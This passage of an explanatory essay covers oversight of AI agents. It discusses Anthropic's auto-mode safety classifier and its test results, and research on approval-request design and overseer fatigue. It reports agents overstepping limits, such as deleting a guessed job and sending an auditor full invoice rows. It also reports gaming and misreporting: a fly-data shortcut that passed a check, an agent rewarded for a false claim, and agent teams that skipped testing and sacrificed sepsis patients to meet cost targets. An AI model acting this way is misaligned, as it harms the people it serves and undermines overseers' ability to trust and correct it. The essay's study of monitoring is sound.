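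One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the payment to the wrong supplier. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block the deletion because the agent guessed the target.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When the agent runs without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so the process ends. An unattended agent then leaves work unfinished instead of possibly taking a wrong action, and the firm needs a heartbeat signal to find out that the agent has stopped.

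Anthropic has published results from several tests.

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff (March 2026) | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped while trying to help (March 2026) | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside (March 2026) | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the tester study (August 2026) | Blocked 89% |

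The last three rows come from test sets with different kinds of action, so they don't show one detection rate changing over time. The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real actions looked like reasonable attempts to solve a problem. With so few real actions, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had authorised.

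The tester study also shows how little a second reviewer can add. The human testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone, though more careful testers might have added more.

False blocks matter less in auto mode than false alarms do in a control room. If one action in 1,000 oversteps, only about one block in six would be correct at the March rates. A person who got alarms that were wrong this often might start ignoring them, but in auto mode the agent deals with most blocks by trying again.

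Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

### Whether people keep watching the reviewer

None of Anthropic's tests measured whether users pay less attention once auto mode is on. If they do, the effect depends on how much they caught before. Someone who caught 14% of dangerous commands is better off leaving them to a reviewer that catches 83% or more, even if they never check another command, while someone who caught 95% is worse off. Anthropic acknowledges that for people who approve every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

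Users could lose more on errors that the reviewer doesn't look for. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files without review, so it wouldn't stop code that ignores refunds, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Participants there resolved 39% of such defects by checking the work themselves. If users read less of the finished code because "auto mode is on", nothing replaces those checks. This worry is reasonable because the flight-task students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors, but nobody seems to have tested it with an automated reviewer.

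AI agents can also check less when they share a job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. The others cost $500 each, so the average would be at least $1,445. The study tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

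A single agent tended to protect the patients. A team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers all running on the same model, sacrificed more of them to save money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the last two.

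Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix the problem. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to four points, and was no longer significant, once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. But a language model identified these behaviours after seeing how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgement. On a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

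Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification.

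The results come from one company's models and can't show how people behave, but they are evidence against assuming that a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes. An invoice firm that adds a second agent should make it responsible for the whole process from mailbox to bank and let it hold a payment, instead of asking it only to review the summary.

### What people should still decide

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that using agents weakens the skills people need to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents to win users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward reports that are easy to approve. This is plausible, given that an agent in *EnvOpt* received full reward despite a false claim, but their paper doesn't show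 it happening.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. That difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Testing whether they can would require studies that follow the same people for months, and most monitoring experiments lasted only a few hours.

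In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh put more of the duty on the companies that build agents. They argue that people can't intervene usefully unless they understand the agent's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Builders more often supply a pause button or an approval request, which is little use to someone who can't tell when to pause the agent or refuse approval.

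In one reported case, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly's data in place of the whole group's. By chance, its answer was close enough to pass the automatic check, and biologists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

A complete log isn't enough either. When five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, they exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. For the invoice clerk, clicking on a payment could open the invoice, purchase order and bank details together. If that cut the cost of a check from $2 to 50 cents, and catching an error still saved $500, checking would be worthwhile when more than one payment in 800 was wrong, instead of one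 in 200.

They also want employers to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise a supervisor becomes what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The accountability experiment with pilots gives this some support, since imposing responsibility on the pilots did not improve their performance.

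Anthropic wants to remove most of the requests instead of making each one easier to judge. It argues that people asked to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day stop reading the requests, and that software now judges them better. The tester study supports this argument when the dangers are obvious, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

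Another proposal keeps the request but changes what it shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the request doesn't reveal the problem. The paper's design shows the user's original instruction and states that the file about to be sent was built from the full rows.

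They compared four designs with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
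| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

When errors are rare, using this design for every request would add a lot of time and many wrongful refusals for each error it stops. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe. Compared with the short description, the consequence design would take about 4.7 hours longer per 1,000 requests and lead people to refuse about 59 more legitimate ones. It would raise the chance of stopping the unsafe request by about 31 percentage points. That could be worthwhile for payments, but not for routine file searches. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people must now trust the stated consequence as well,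 and they have not yet tested whether people notice when it is wrong.

One proposal is to let software block clear violations and send people the cases where evidence is missing. This could reduce the number of checks that find nothing. If four of every ten payments that reach a clerk are wrong, the clerk will keep finding errors and have good reason to keep looking. But the clerk would also see fewer ordinary payments, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would expect the clerk to get worse at matching invoices. A firm could test this by planting the same kinds of wrong payment before it introduces the software and again six months later, then comparing how many the clerk catches.
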